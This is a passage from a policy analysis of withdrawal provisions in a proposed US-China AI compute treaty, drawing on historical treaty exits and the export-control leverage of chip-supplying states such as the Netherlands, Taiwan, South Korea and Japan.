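If a frontier data centre really took a year to build, members could safely accept a notice period almost as long as the one Scher and colleagues propose. If it took four months, an outsider could train for eight months while members, still bound by a year's notice, could not match it. Even a four-month notice period would be too long if members took time to discover the construction or decide what it meant. Finke notes that monitoring chips could reveal an outsider's plans earlier, which would allow a longer notice period.

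The result also depends heavily on the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit, which an outsider could reach within a few weeks using a thousand H100s in an existing building, without a frontier data centre. *B* would then be close to zero, and no useful notice period would protect the members.

The calculation also does not determine how much notice a leading state should give, since its data centres already exist. The remaining members would want as much warning as possible, to negotiate, adjust their own plans or arrange to cut off supplies. Four months would also be barely enough time to disable a departing state's chips, given that Scher and colleagues allow 120 days just for each country to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities when the treaty begins.

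One solution would be two notice periods. A state could leave after four months or less if it showed that an outsider was about to overtake the members, while any other departing state would have to wait a year. The members would need a quick way to judge the evidence, or every departing government would claim the shorter period.

### Jointly held hardware keys

A long notice period still depends on the departing state keeping its word. Several proposals would instead let other members disable the departing state's chips. Scher and colleagues describe two ways, though their draft treaty requires neither. In the first, American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres that let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. In the second, every new chip has a built-in lock and works only while several governments approve its licence. If a state leaves,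 the others withhold approval and its locked chips stop working.

Licences would probably be harder to evade than a shutdown switch. A state could block the shutdown signal to keep its chips running, but if it blocked licence renewals, the licences would expire and the chips would stop.

The number of keys matters too. If only the United States and China hold keys and every chip needs both, a departing state loses the use of its chips but can also stop the other's by withholding its approval. If every chip needs only one key, the departing state can keep its chips running by approving them itself. Requiring any two of three keys avoids both problems. China could not run its chips alone after leaving, while the United States and the third keyholder could keep theirs running. Beijing would want to know who held the third key, because an American ally could help Washington switch off China's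 chips at any time. The two governments might therefore need several keyholders from outside both camps, which would give middle powers a real role in the agreement.

States have strong reasons to refuse such a system. A foreign government could threaten to stop the chips that run a country's banks or hospitals during a dispute about trade or Taiwan. A thief who obtained the keys could do the same. In a military crisis, each side might want to switch off the other's chips before losing its own. Governments could exempt military chips, but those chips could then be used for secret training. Permissive action links are also an imperfect precedent, because the Soviet Union learned how to lock its own weapons and did not give Washington a key. The United States would have more to lose than China because it has far more compute at home.

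The locks also have to work against a state that has the chips in its own buildings and a strong reason to break them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms secure enough to govern chips remotely would take two to five years to develop. They think adding these mechanisms to existing chips could take another one or two years. Unless development started well before the treaty, much of Finke's five-year first phase could pass before the keys worked.

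A simpler alternative is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy the chips if their owner's government left the agreement. The United States may not allow this. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, President Trump said on 20 November that he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers.

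### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China have begun to talk about the risks of AI, but they have not announced any limits on developing it. They held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

US and Chinese negotiators returned to AI during trade talks in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at a later summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to create a safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports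 that, according to the White House, the new Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, saying that the governments were setting up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him describing both as still in progress. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected the two sides to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and President Xi Jinping were about to meet.

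They met there for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Trump said they had also agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms, but TVN24 gives no details of them. Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

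VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a formal session. The governments may be counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about American controls on AI chips. If the truce collapsed, the dialogue could end too, since no announced rule obliges either government to keep talking.

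Scher and colleagues outline stages leading to their treaty, which offer a way to measure this progress. The first stage is a joint declaration by the two leaders and early sharing of information. The second adds secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these two stages. The dialogue has produced a spoken understanding and a promised warning channel, which are small parts of the first two stages.

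The later stages would need a large change in American policy. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that the technology needs watching. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Neither state has yet accepted an obligation on frontier AI development that would need exit terms.

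### The objections of other states and the reply

Other governments would have many reasons to object to the draft by Scher and colleagues. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt or ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect without their consent. American and Chinese inspectors would approve training runs in France or Japan, but French and Japanese inspectors would have no equivalent right in the United States or China. The two leading states would also receive everything the technical body learned. A South Korean chipmaker might reasonably worry that its trade secrets would reach its American and Chinese competitors, despite the precautions the draft requires.

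Chokepoint states would also lose control over their own exports. A member would need the Council's consent to sell chip-making equipment even to another member. The Netherlands could not let ASML ship a lithography machine to Japan if either Washington or Beijing objected. The Council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, which would reduce sales for companies in Taiwan and South Korea. These governments would give up much of the leverage that might protect them if a leading state left.

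Restrictions on chips and the threat of protective actions would make staying out worse than joining. Governments might therefore join mainly out of fear, and those that did would have little loyalty to the agreement if a leading state began to leave.

Defenders of the plan can reply that equal votes would not give other states much control over frontier AI, because either leading state could refuse to join and keep developing it. The unequal treaty would at least restrain the two countries whose laboratories pose the greatest danger. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the risks, and they suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure as further incentives. They also point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties even though it allows only five of them to have nuclear weapons.

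This reply justifies a special position for the United States and China better than it justifies excluding everyone else from the Council. The two need South Korean, Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese cooperation to track chips, and they would need it even more after one of them left. If a few of these states had seats, the Council would have members who could carry on after either leading state left. To keep decisions manageable, the treaty could require both leading states and a majority of the others to approve changes. It would then need a rule ending a departing state's veto as soon as that state gave notice.

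## What happened when states left other agreements

No state has left an AI agency, but large states have left health, climate and arms agreements. If coverage determined how much an exit weakens an agreement, each one would have lost roughly the leaver's share of what it governed. The table lists ten departures in order of that share. It includes a suspension and a refusal to join, because both had effects much like an exit.

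| Agreement | Governed activity | Leaver and its share | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 | Operational missile defences | United States, 0% | Nothing |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | Nuclear facilities | North Korea, far below 1% | All other members |
| UNESCO, end of 2026 | World Heritage sites, among other things | United States, 2% (22% of dues) | All other members |
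| Kyoto Protocol, 2012 | Industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Canada, 3% | All other members, but fewer with new targets |
| World Health Organization, 2026 | Health of the world's people | United States, 4% (22% of dues) | 193 members, with less money and staff |
| Paris Agreement, 2026 | Greenhouse gas emissions | United States, about 11% | All other members |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1936 | Battleship tonnage | Japan, 18% | Nothing, then a weaker treaty among three of the five powers |
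| North Pacific fur seal convention, 1941 | Sealskin production | Japan, under 20% | A US–Canadian agreement and Soviet rules |
| Kyoto Protocol, 2001 | As above | United States, 36% (never joined) | In force from 2005 |
| New START, 2023 | Deployed long-range nuclear warheads | Russia, 52% (suspended) | Limits without inspections, until 2026 |

A departing state's share of the governed activity poorly predicts what happens to the agreement. Three treaties collapsed after a state with less than a fifth of that activity left, while Kyoto came into force without the largest emitter on its list. It mattered more whether the other members still had a reason to comply. For example, a country benefits from vaccinating its children whether or not the United States belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO), but a country that stops building battleships is safer only if its rivals stop too.

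### Health and heritage

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet*. WHO lost a lot of money, although few of the world's patients live in the United States. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), the American share was 22 percent of members' compulsory dues and 15.6 percent of total 2022–23 revenue, which includes voluntary payments.

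The share was much higher in some programmes. According to Swissinfo, the United States paid for 34 percent of WHO's emergency work in 2024–25, about half of its tuberculosis work and 75 percent of its work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases. The United States has about 10,000 of the world's nearly 11 million new tuberculosis cases a year, or 0.1 percent. So when it left, WHO lost about half the money for its tuberculosis work, while the remaining member states still had nearly all the cases.

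WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Health Policy Watch reports that staff numbers had fallen 9.4 percent by December 2025, and that cuts had reached nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Major European donors also cut their health spending, so the American exit did not cause all of this. WHO's work continued, though more slowly, and UN News (2026) reports that its emergency mental health support spread from 28 to 48 percent of countries. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, the poorest countries warned that WHO was losing technical capacity, especially in its national offices, according to Think Global Health.

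The remaining members have replaced part of the money by raising their dues 20 percent for 2026–27. They accounted for 78 percent of the old dues, so if they all pay, the new total will be about 94 percent of what it was with the American share. Voluntary contributions are harder to replace because no member has to make them. An AI agency that relied on a leading state for donated staff or free computing time would have the same problem.

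When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it first paid its dues for the current year. It left owing $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. WHO says the withdrawal is not complete until the United States pays, but the State Department refused to pay and American staff have gone home. If WHO could not collect this debt, an AI agency would struggle to make a departing United States give up chips worth a thousand times as much.

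The United States is leaving UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, again on 31 December 2026. Its share of dues is also 22 percent here, but that is only about 8 percent of the total budget, because UNESCO found other donors after the United States stopped paying in 2011. In mid-2025 the United States had 26 of the 1,248 World Heritage sites. Those sites can stay on the list because a separate treaty protects them, and the United States stayed in that treaty when it last left UNESCO in 2018.

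### Climate agreements and the 55 percent rule

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. It could come into force only after at least 55 states ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent, so its refusal to join in 2001 left countries with 63.9 percent to meet the threshold. Australia, with 2.1 percent, also stayed out.

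That left 61.8 percent, only 6.8 points more than the protocol needed, so the European Union (24.2 percent), Japan (8.5) and Russia (17.4) could each block it by not ratifying. After the European Union and Japan ratified in 2002, only Russia could supply the missing share.

Russia used its position to win concessions. Negotiators had already nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, and in 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol that November, and it came into force in February 2005. The ratification threshold had protected the other members from being bound almost alone, but it also let one state demand major concessions for joining.

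The Kyoto Protocol later lost most of its coverage, though only one state, Canada, withdrew. Canada had just 3.3 percent of the 1990 emissions. Japan and Russia stayed in but declined new targets for 2013–2020. The countries with targets in that period produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions.

The Paris Agreement also had a 55 percent threshold for coming into force, based on world emissions, and took effect in 2016. The United States, which produces about 11 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other state has followed it, and staying is easy because members set their own targets.

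Because the obligations were easy, membership was also a poor measure of a country's effort. Finke notes that by September 2025, seven months after the deadline for new climate plans, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one. The Paris case is good evidence that a loose standards agreement can keep its members after an American exit, but much weaker evidence that an agreement requiring members to give something up could do the same.

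### Arms treaties between two rivals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When the United States left in 2002, it had no such defences in operation, while Russia had a system around Moscow. The American exit still ended the treaty, because it had only two parties.

When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia lost the American promise not to build missile defences. The United States had far more money and technology for missile defence, so its share would be well above half if measured by what each side could have built. Compute is a better measure for an AI agency than deployed systems were for the ABM Treaty, because it reflects what a state could train as well as what it has trained. It would still leave out chips that a state could quickly buy.

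President George W. Bush said publicly that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states, a reason that had little to do with Russia. Russia responded to the exit by dropping START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never come into force. But the two governments had signed a new warhead agreement a few weeks earlier, so the damage to the rest of arms control was limited.

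Their last such agreement, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 and the United States 1,420, which gave Russia 52 percent of the combined total. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 without formally withdrawing. It stopped sharing data and did not let inspectors back in, and the United States then withheld much of its own data. Both said they would keep to the warhead limits, but each had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026.

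Without inspectors, the two nuclear powers could still count much of each other's arsenals by satellite, because missile silos and submarines are large. Satellites can also find data centres, but their images cannot show what the chips inside are computing. An AI agency that lost its inspectors would therefore know much less than the two nuclear powers did.

North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a different effect. North Korea gave notice in 1993, revoked it before it took effect, and withdrew in 2003. Finke notes that many members do not accept the withdrawal as valid. North Korea had a tiny part of the world's nuclear industry, and no other state has left. But in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon, which the treaty was meant to prevent. The treaty's nearly complete membership did not help North Korea's neighbours, and a compute cap would have the same weakness.

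### The fur seal convention

Between 1911 and 1941, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) protected the fur seals of the North Pacific. Hunters had been shooting seals at sea, where many wounded animals escaped and died. The herd on America's Pribilof Islands had fallen to about 132,000 by 1910, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *International Fur Seal Treaty Negotiated 50 Years Ago* (1961).

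The four states banned sealing at sea and shared the skins taken on land, so countries with few seals of their own earned money by not hunting. Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (University of Oregon text), the United States gave Japan and Canada 15 percent each of the Pribilof harvest. It also paid Japan and Britain $200,000 each in advance, which it would later recover in skins.

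The parties also refused to import skins without an official mark. This rule was powerful in 1911 because Britain was a party to the agreement and, until 1913, all raw sealskins went to London, where a small group of workers knew how to process them. A sealer from a country outside the convention would therefore have had trouble selling the catch.

Japan gave notice in October 1940 that it would leave the fur seal convention. According to Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*, Japan's reasons were that the seals were no longer in danger and were now harming Japanese fisheries. Under Article 16, any party could end the convention for all of them by giving twelve months' notice. The Pribilof herd supplied about 80 percent of the world's sealskins in 1961. If its share was similar in 1940, Japan's own small herd must have produced less than 20 percent.

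Yet the herd did not collapse. It had about 1.5 million seals in both the 1930s and 1961. The United States and Canada protected it under a 1942 agreement, the Soviet Union made its own rules, and these three countries and Japan signed a new treaty in 1957. Japan was at war with the United States from December 1941, which probably kept its sealers out of the eastern Pacific, so nobody knows whether the smaller agreement would have worked in peacetime.

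### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a compute cap, because it set numerical limits on an expensive technology that a few rivals controlled. It limited each power's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), set these limits:

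| Power | Limit (tons) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30.6% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 30.6% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18.4% |
| France | 175,000 | 10.2% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10.2% |

Japan's share was similar by other measures. It had about 17 percent of the tonnage that the powers could keep in 1922 and 17 percent of the allowance for aircraft carriers. By the coverage formula, Japan's exit should have left about 82 percent of capital-ship tonnage under the treaty, but it left none.

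The Washington Naval Treaty's termination clause was the immediate reason the treaty ended for all five powers when Japan left. Under Article XXIII, in the text published by ibiblio, the treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if any power gave notice at least two years before that date. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. Either way, one power's notice would end it "as regards all the Contracting Powers". Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, so from 1 January 1937 the treaty no longer limited what any of the five powers could build.

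This broke no rule. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the US secretary of state, Hull (1934), regretted Japan's decision but accepted that any nation may choose not to renew a treaty. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, according to its ambassador, Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, but none agreed. The other four therefore lost a treaty that none of them was willing to end then.

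Under Article XXIII, Japan's notice ended the treaty for every power at the same time, without Britain or the United States having to decide to leave. If the article had released only the power that gave notice, they could have given notice a month after Japan and been free a month after it. So if they were going to follow Japan anyway, the clause brought forward their release only by the time they would have taken to decide.

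The other powers' next actions suggest that they would have followed Japan. Article XXIII of the Washington treaty required a conference within a year of the notice, so they had time to agree on new totals without Japan, and nothing in the treaty prevented them. Instead, the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty in March 1936 that limited the size and guns of each ship but not the number of ships. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces its preamble, which names only those three. Together they had held 71 percent of the Washington tonnage allowance. Britain laid down two battleships the day after the Washington limits expired. In 1938 the three raised their maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because they suspected, correctly, that Japan was building larger ones. The *Yamato*, then under construction, was to be about 64,000 tons.

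Rivalry therefore explains most of the lasting loss, and the clause its timing. Japan wanted to end the ratios that kept its fleet at 60 percent of the American one, and it had occupied Manchuria in 1931. According to The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934), Japan's notice had been expected for so long that it made no material change to the international situation. France had also disliked its ratio since 1922, and newspapers reported its reaction to the Japanese notice as "So much the better", according to Papers Past's *Full Security*. Germany, which was rearming, had never been a party.

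The 18 percent figure also understates what Japan's exit meant to the United States. Japan had 315,000 of the two navies' combined 840,000 tons, or 37.5 percent. The United States had to guard two oceans, so the fleets were even closer in size in the western Pacific. A rival's share matters most relative to the member that fears it. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute but 12 percent of the combined US and Chinese total, so by this measure it is a weaker rival than Japan was. However, its laboratories are only months behind, and software can spread faster than a navy could build battleships.

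The treaty still held for more than 13 years after it came into force in August 1923. No power could leave during that time, although a power at war could suspend most of its duties. The powers could plan around a fixed term and had long notice of its end. Finke regards the treaty as relatively successful, which is one reason he would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement that faced no outside competitor.

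Two years is a very long notice period for a treaty. Even Finke's four months would fall outside the shortest quarter of the notice periods that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau compared in 2010. New START required three months, the ABM Treaty six, and the Paris Agreement and the fur seal convention twelve. The Washington powers could accept a longer period because a battleship took about four years to build and they all stayed bound until the same day. Japanese engineers could design the *Yamato* during the notice period but could not start building it without breaking the treaty.

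### Agreements that enforce themselves

A clause that ends an agreement for everybody if one state leaves can discourage states from leaving, because a state that left would lose the benefit of the others' restraint. The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of such threats in the 1990s. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, even though no higher authority can compel states to stay or join.

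A simple version has ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1.

1. A state acting alone would pay 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing.
2. Four states that act together each gain 4 and pay 3.5, which leaves them 0.5 better off.
3. If one of the four leaves, the other three would gain 3 each at a cost of 3.5, so they stop too. The leaver ends up with nothing, and it therefore stays.
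4. If there are five members and one leaves, the other four continue. The leaver now receives 4 for free, compared with the 1.5 it had as a member, so it goes.

The agreement ends up with four members. If all ten states took part, each would gain 6.5, for a total of 65. With only four members, the total is 26, of which the members gain 2 and the six outsiders gain 24. In this model, a self-enforcing agreement can keep nearly everyone only when cooperation brings barely any net benefit.

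A rule that one exit ends the agreement would keep all ten members in if they believed it. But after one exit, the other nine would each still gain 5.5 by continuing, so they would be tempted to sign a new agreement immediately. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* raises a similar doubt about a pact to control desert locusts in the Near East, where a harsher punishment may not have been credible. WHO's members would likewise not stop fighting disease to punish Washington. In 1936 the threat to end the naval agreement was entirely credible, but it failed because Japan preferred a naval race to the fleet ratios.

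The North Pacific fur seal convention is the main example in Barrett (2003), *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation*. His slides, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, list what made it work: it banned sealing at sea, redistributed the catch, enforced participation and compliance, and deterred newcomers. The shared skins gave Japan a reason to stay, and Article 16 added a penalty for leaving, since the payments ended if one member left. An AI agency might similarly share access to compute or models, which members would lose if they left. That would give middle powers more reason to stay than the United States, which already has most of both.

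A minimum participation rule applies the same logic before an agreement takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol bound no state until enough had joined, so a government could ratify early without fear of being bound alone. But the threshold has no effect once the agreement is in force.

An AI agency could suspend its members' obligations whenever the share of compute it covered fell below a threshold. If the threshold were 80 percent, a US exit would release every remaining member because coverage would fall to 28 percent, but a Chinese exit would leave coverage at 90 percent and American laboratories still bound. A compute cap would therefore need a rule that suspended obligations if either the United States or China left. This would protect the state that stayed, but it would also let either state end the cap for the whole world, as Japan did with the naval limits.

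### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to measure the separate effects of share, rivalry and treaty design, and these ten are not independent. The United States was the state that left in five of them. Japan left both of the treaties with more than two parties that collapsed, within six years of each other, as it moved toward war. None of the cases involves China, so they offer no direct evidence of how other governments would react if it left an agency.

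The worst collapses also came in arms control, where a few rivals held most of the weapons. The table cannot separate the effect of concentration from the effect of fear, because it includes no case in which a single state accounted for most of a peaceful activity and then left, with no rival to fear. An AI agency that only set product standards might be such a case.

Looking only at famous exits hides other ways agreements fail. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty banning such weapons, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories but covers none of the world's warheads, because no nuclear-armed state has ever joined it. A list of exits omits treaties that the leading states never joined, although these most resemble an AI agency without its leading states.

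## Whether chokepoint states could and would press the United States

When a large member left a treaty, the remaining members usually had little they could withhold from it. An AI agency might have more leverage over the United States if the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stayed, because American companies cannot expand their data centres for long without goods from those four. But each of the four also depends on the United States, so how much pressure they could apply depends on how much retaliation they could endure. Their governments also may not want to try, since so far they have mostly joined American plans for the supply chain.

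### What each state could withhold and what it could lose

The Dutch government could refuse export licences for ASML's lithography machines and for the spare parts and engineers that keep them running. ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan, and sells most of them to factories in Asia. An embargo on the United States alone would therefore barely affect the production of American-designed chips. To hurt American AI companies, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC in Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers, or make them accept the agency's conditions, and two of the Netherlands' most important partners would suffer before the United States did.

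ASML also needs American help to build its EUV machines. Only its San Diego subsidiary, working with the German laser company Trumpf, can make the EUV light source, which has more than 450,000 parts. ASML also has a large research base in Connecticut and makes inspection tools in California. It builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If Washington stopped exports from the American sites, ASML could finish only the machines for which it already had parts.

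Taiwan could do the most damage. It makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of domestic demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, but Taiwan has called a shift on that scale impossible. In May 2026 only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was running.

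North American customers provided about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, so a Taiwanese embargo on the United States would devastate the company. Taiwan also buys most of its weapons from the United States and would need American help if China attacked. Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield" because the United States would lose so much in an invasion. Cutting off American customers would remove one of Washington's main reasons to defend the island.

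Trade has tied Taiwan more closely to the United States. In a January 2026 agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government promised another $250 billion in credit. The Stimson Center notes that companies can avoid certain American tariffs only by investing enough in US production. It also reports that American pressure to move factories has reduced Taiwanese trust in Washington. That could make Taiwan more willing to join other suppliers in pressing the United States, but Taiwan would still depend on the United States for protection.

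South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, and Micron could not quickly replace both SK Hynix and Samsung. Both Korean companies also have large memory factories in China, which need American permission to bring in American equipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the companies' standing permission and later replaced it with yearly approvals. The United States can therefore pressure the companies without acting against their factories in South Korea. South Korea also relies on American troops to help deter North Korea.

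Japan could stop exporting the light-sensitive coatings, insulating film and wafers that chip factories use. Most of these goods are cheap compared with the chips made from them, so Japanese companies would lose much less revenue than their customers. The coatings also deteriorate, so chipmakers cannot stockpile them for years. But Japan is vulnerable because it depends on American military protection and on car exports to the United States. In 2025 it promised $550 billion of investment in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs.

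Washington could also put pressure on all four. It could order Nvidia to stop selling them AI chips, withhold chip-design software, or close American markets to their goods. It could stop American companies from providing cloud services to their governments and businesses, many of which could not switch providers quickly. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's foreign users showed that Washington could also cut off access to AI models in a day. Most of these measures would cost American companies sales, but Washington could choose the ones that hurt the other side more.

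### The foreign direct product rule

American export law normally follows American goods. It applies to anything in the United States, to American-made goods wherever they are, and to foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts:

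1. The Commerce Department specifies which goods it wants to control and which buyers or countries it wants to keep them from.
2. It checks how the foreign company makes those goods. The rule applies if the company directly uses specified American technology or software, or if its factory relies on major equipment that came from such technology.
3. The company then needs an American licence to supply those buyers, even if the goods never pass through the United States.
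4. If it sells without one, it risks fines and could lose access to American parts and software.

The first Trump administration used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. TSMC then stopped making chips for Huawei because TSMC's factories use American equipment. The Commerce Department can also lower the 25 percent threshold to zero for a particular good, so that a single controlled American part brings the good under American law.

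These powers let Washington block sales but not compel them, so it could not use them to make ASML send a machine to Arizona or make SK Hynix supply Nvidia. It could only punish a refusal, for example by blocking the company's sales elsewhere. If it did that to ASML, TSMC would get fewer machines and eventually make fewer chips for American customers.

The rule could be more useful to Washington if the United States left an AI agency and China stayed. The remaining members might want to reward China for accepting inspections by selling it better chip-making equipment. Washington could veto many of those sales, which would leave the agency with less to offer China, its strongest remaining AI power.

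### A bill that would tighten control over allies

Congress is considering a bill that would require the government to use these powers when allies' controls on China are weaker than its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give officials 150 days to persuade allied suppliers to match American restrictions, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, officials would have to bring its equipment under American law.

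The bill could reach any foreign product with any controlled American content, as well as products containing chips that are presumed to depend on American technology, software or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and most chips depend on American software or equipment at some stage of production, so the bill's definition would cover nearly all advanced machines.

The MATCH Act's largest immediate effect would be on servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers cannot legally service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The bill would end this difference by restricting repairs, software updates and even remote advice.

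A House committee approved a milder version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by amuseonx, a newsletter that opposes the bill. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days. It creates a presumption that officials will refuse licences, whereas the original text requires refusal. Both versions would expire after five years.

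By the end of November Congress had not passed the bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools, but its sponsors hoped to include it in the annual defence bill. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was focused on preventing the restrictions from passing. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter rules would speed up China's work on competing machines.

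The MATCH Act covers exports to China and a few other states, so it would not directly punish an ally for supporting an AI agency. But it would strengthen Washington's claim to decide where allied equipment may go. An ally could regain control of its exports only by adopting rules with the same practical effect.

### What the Dutch gained and conceded

The Netherlands has spent two years bargaining with Washington over ASML's sales to China. The talks concerned immersion machines, the most capable deep ultraviolet lithography machines, because the Dutch had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks.

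| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of its own chip-making equipment |
| January 2023 | The two governments reach an unpublished deal on ASML's immersion machines |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the most advanced models |
| September 2023 | It licenses further deliveries to China until January |
| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over some older models with any controlled American content |
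| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two advanced models |
| September 2024 | It controls the older models itself, and the United States gives up its claim to license them |
| December 2024 | The United States extends the foreign direct product rule to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The Dutch got some of what they wanted. They had complained that American deposition and etching equipment helped Chinese factories manage without EUV machines, and Washington restricted that equipment first. An American official publicly called this a "down payment". In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over licences for the older machines, which let the Dutch tell Beijing that they had been forced to act. The Dutch recovered control over those licences a year later.

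The delay also gave ASML time to sell to China. China's share of its revenue rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and it reportedly shipped 21 deep ultraviolet machines there in October 2023. But the delay was not really a Dutch victory, because the two governments had agreed on the timetable in January, and American officials objected when they learned how many machines ASML was shipping under the new licences.

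The Netherlands conceded on the main issue, adopting controls that most interviewees thought it would not have adopted when it did without American pressure. The former American officials said the United States held back the foreign direct product rule to keep good relations with allies and, to a lesser extent, because of the risk that foreign companies would stop using American parts. None of them gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

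An earlier dispute ended the same way. During Trump's first term, Washington could not legally block an EUV machine bound for China because the machine had too little American content. According to amuseonx, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

These cases show how hard it was for one ally to refuse an American request, but the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers. Former American officials may also understate the concerns they had at the time. Still, threatening to cut off the United States would have been riskier than refusing to impose controls on China, and the Dutch gave in even on the controls.

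Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only under three conditions. The leading power must be unable to replace the goods easily, it must lose more from a cut-off than the supplier does, and the supplier must be able to survive retaliation long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

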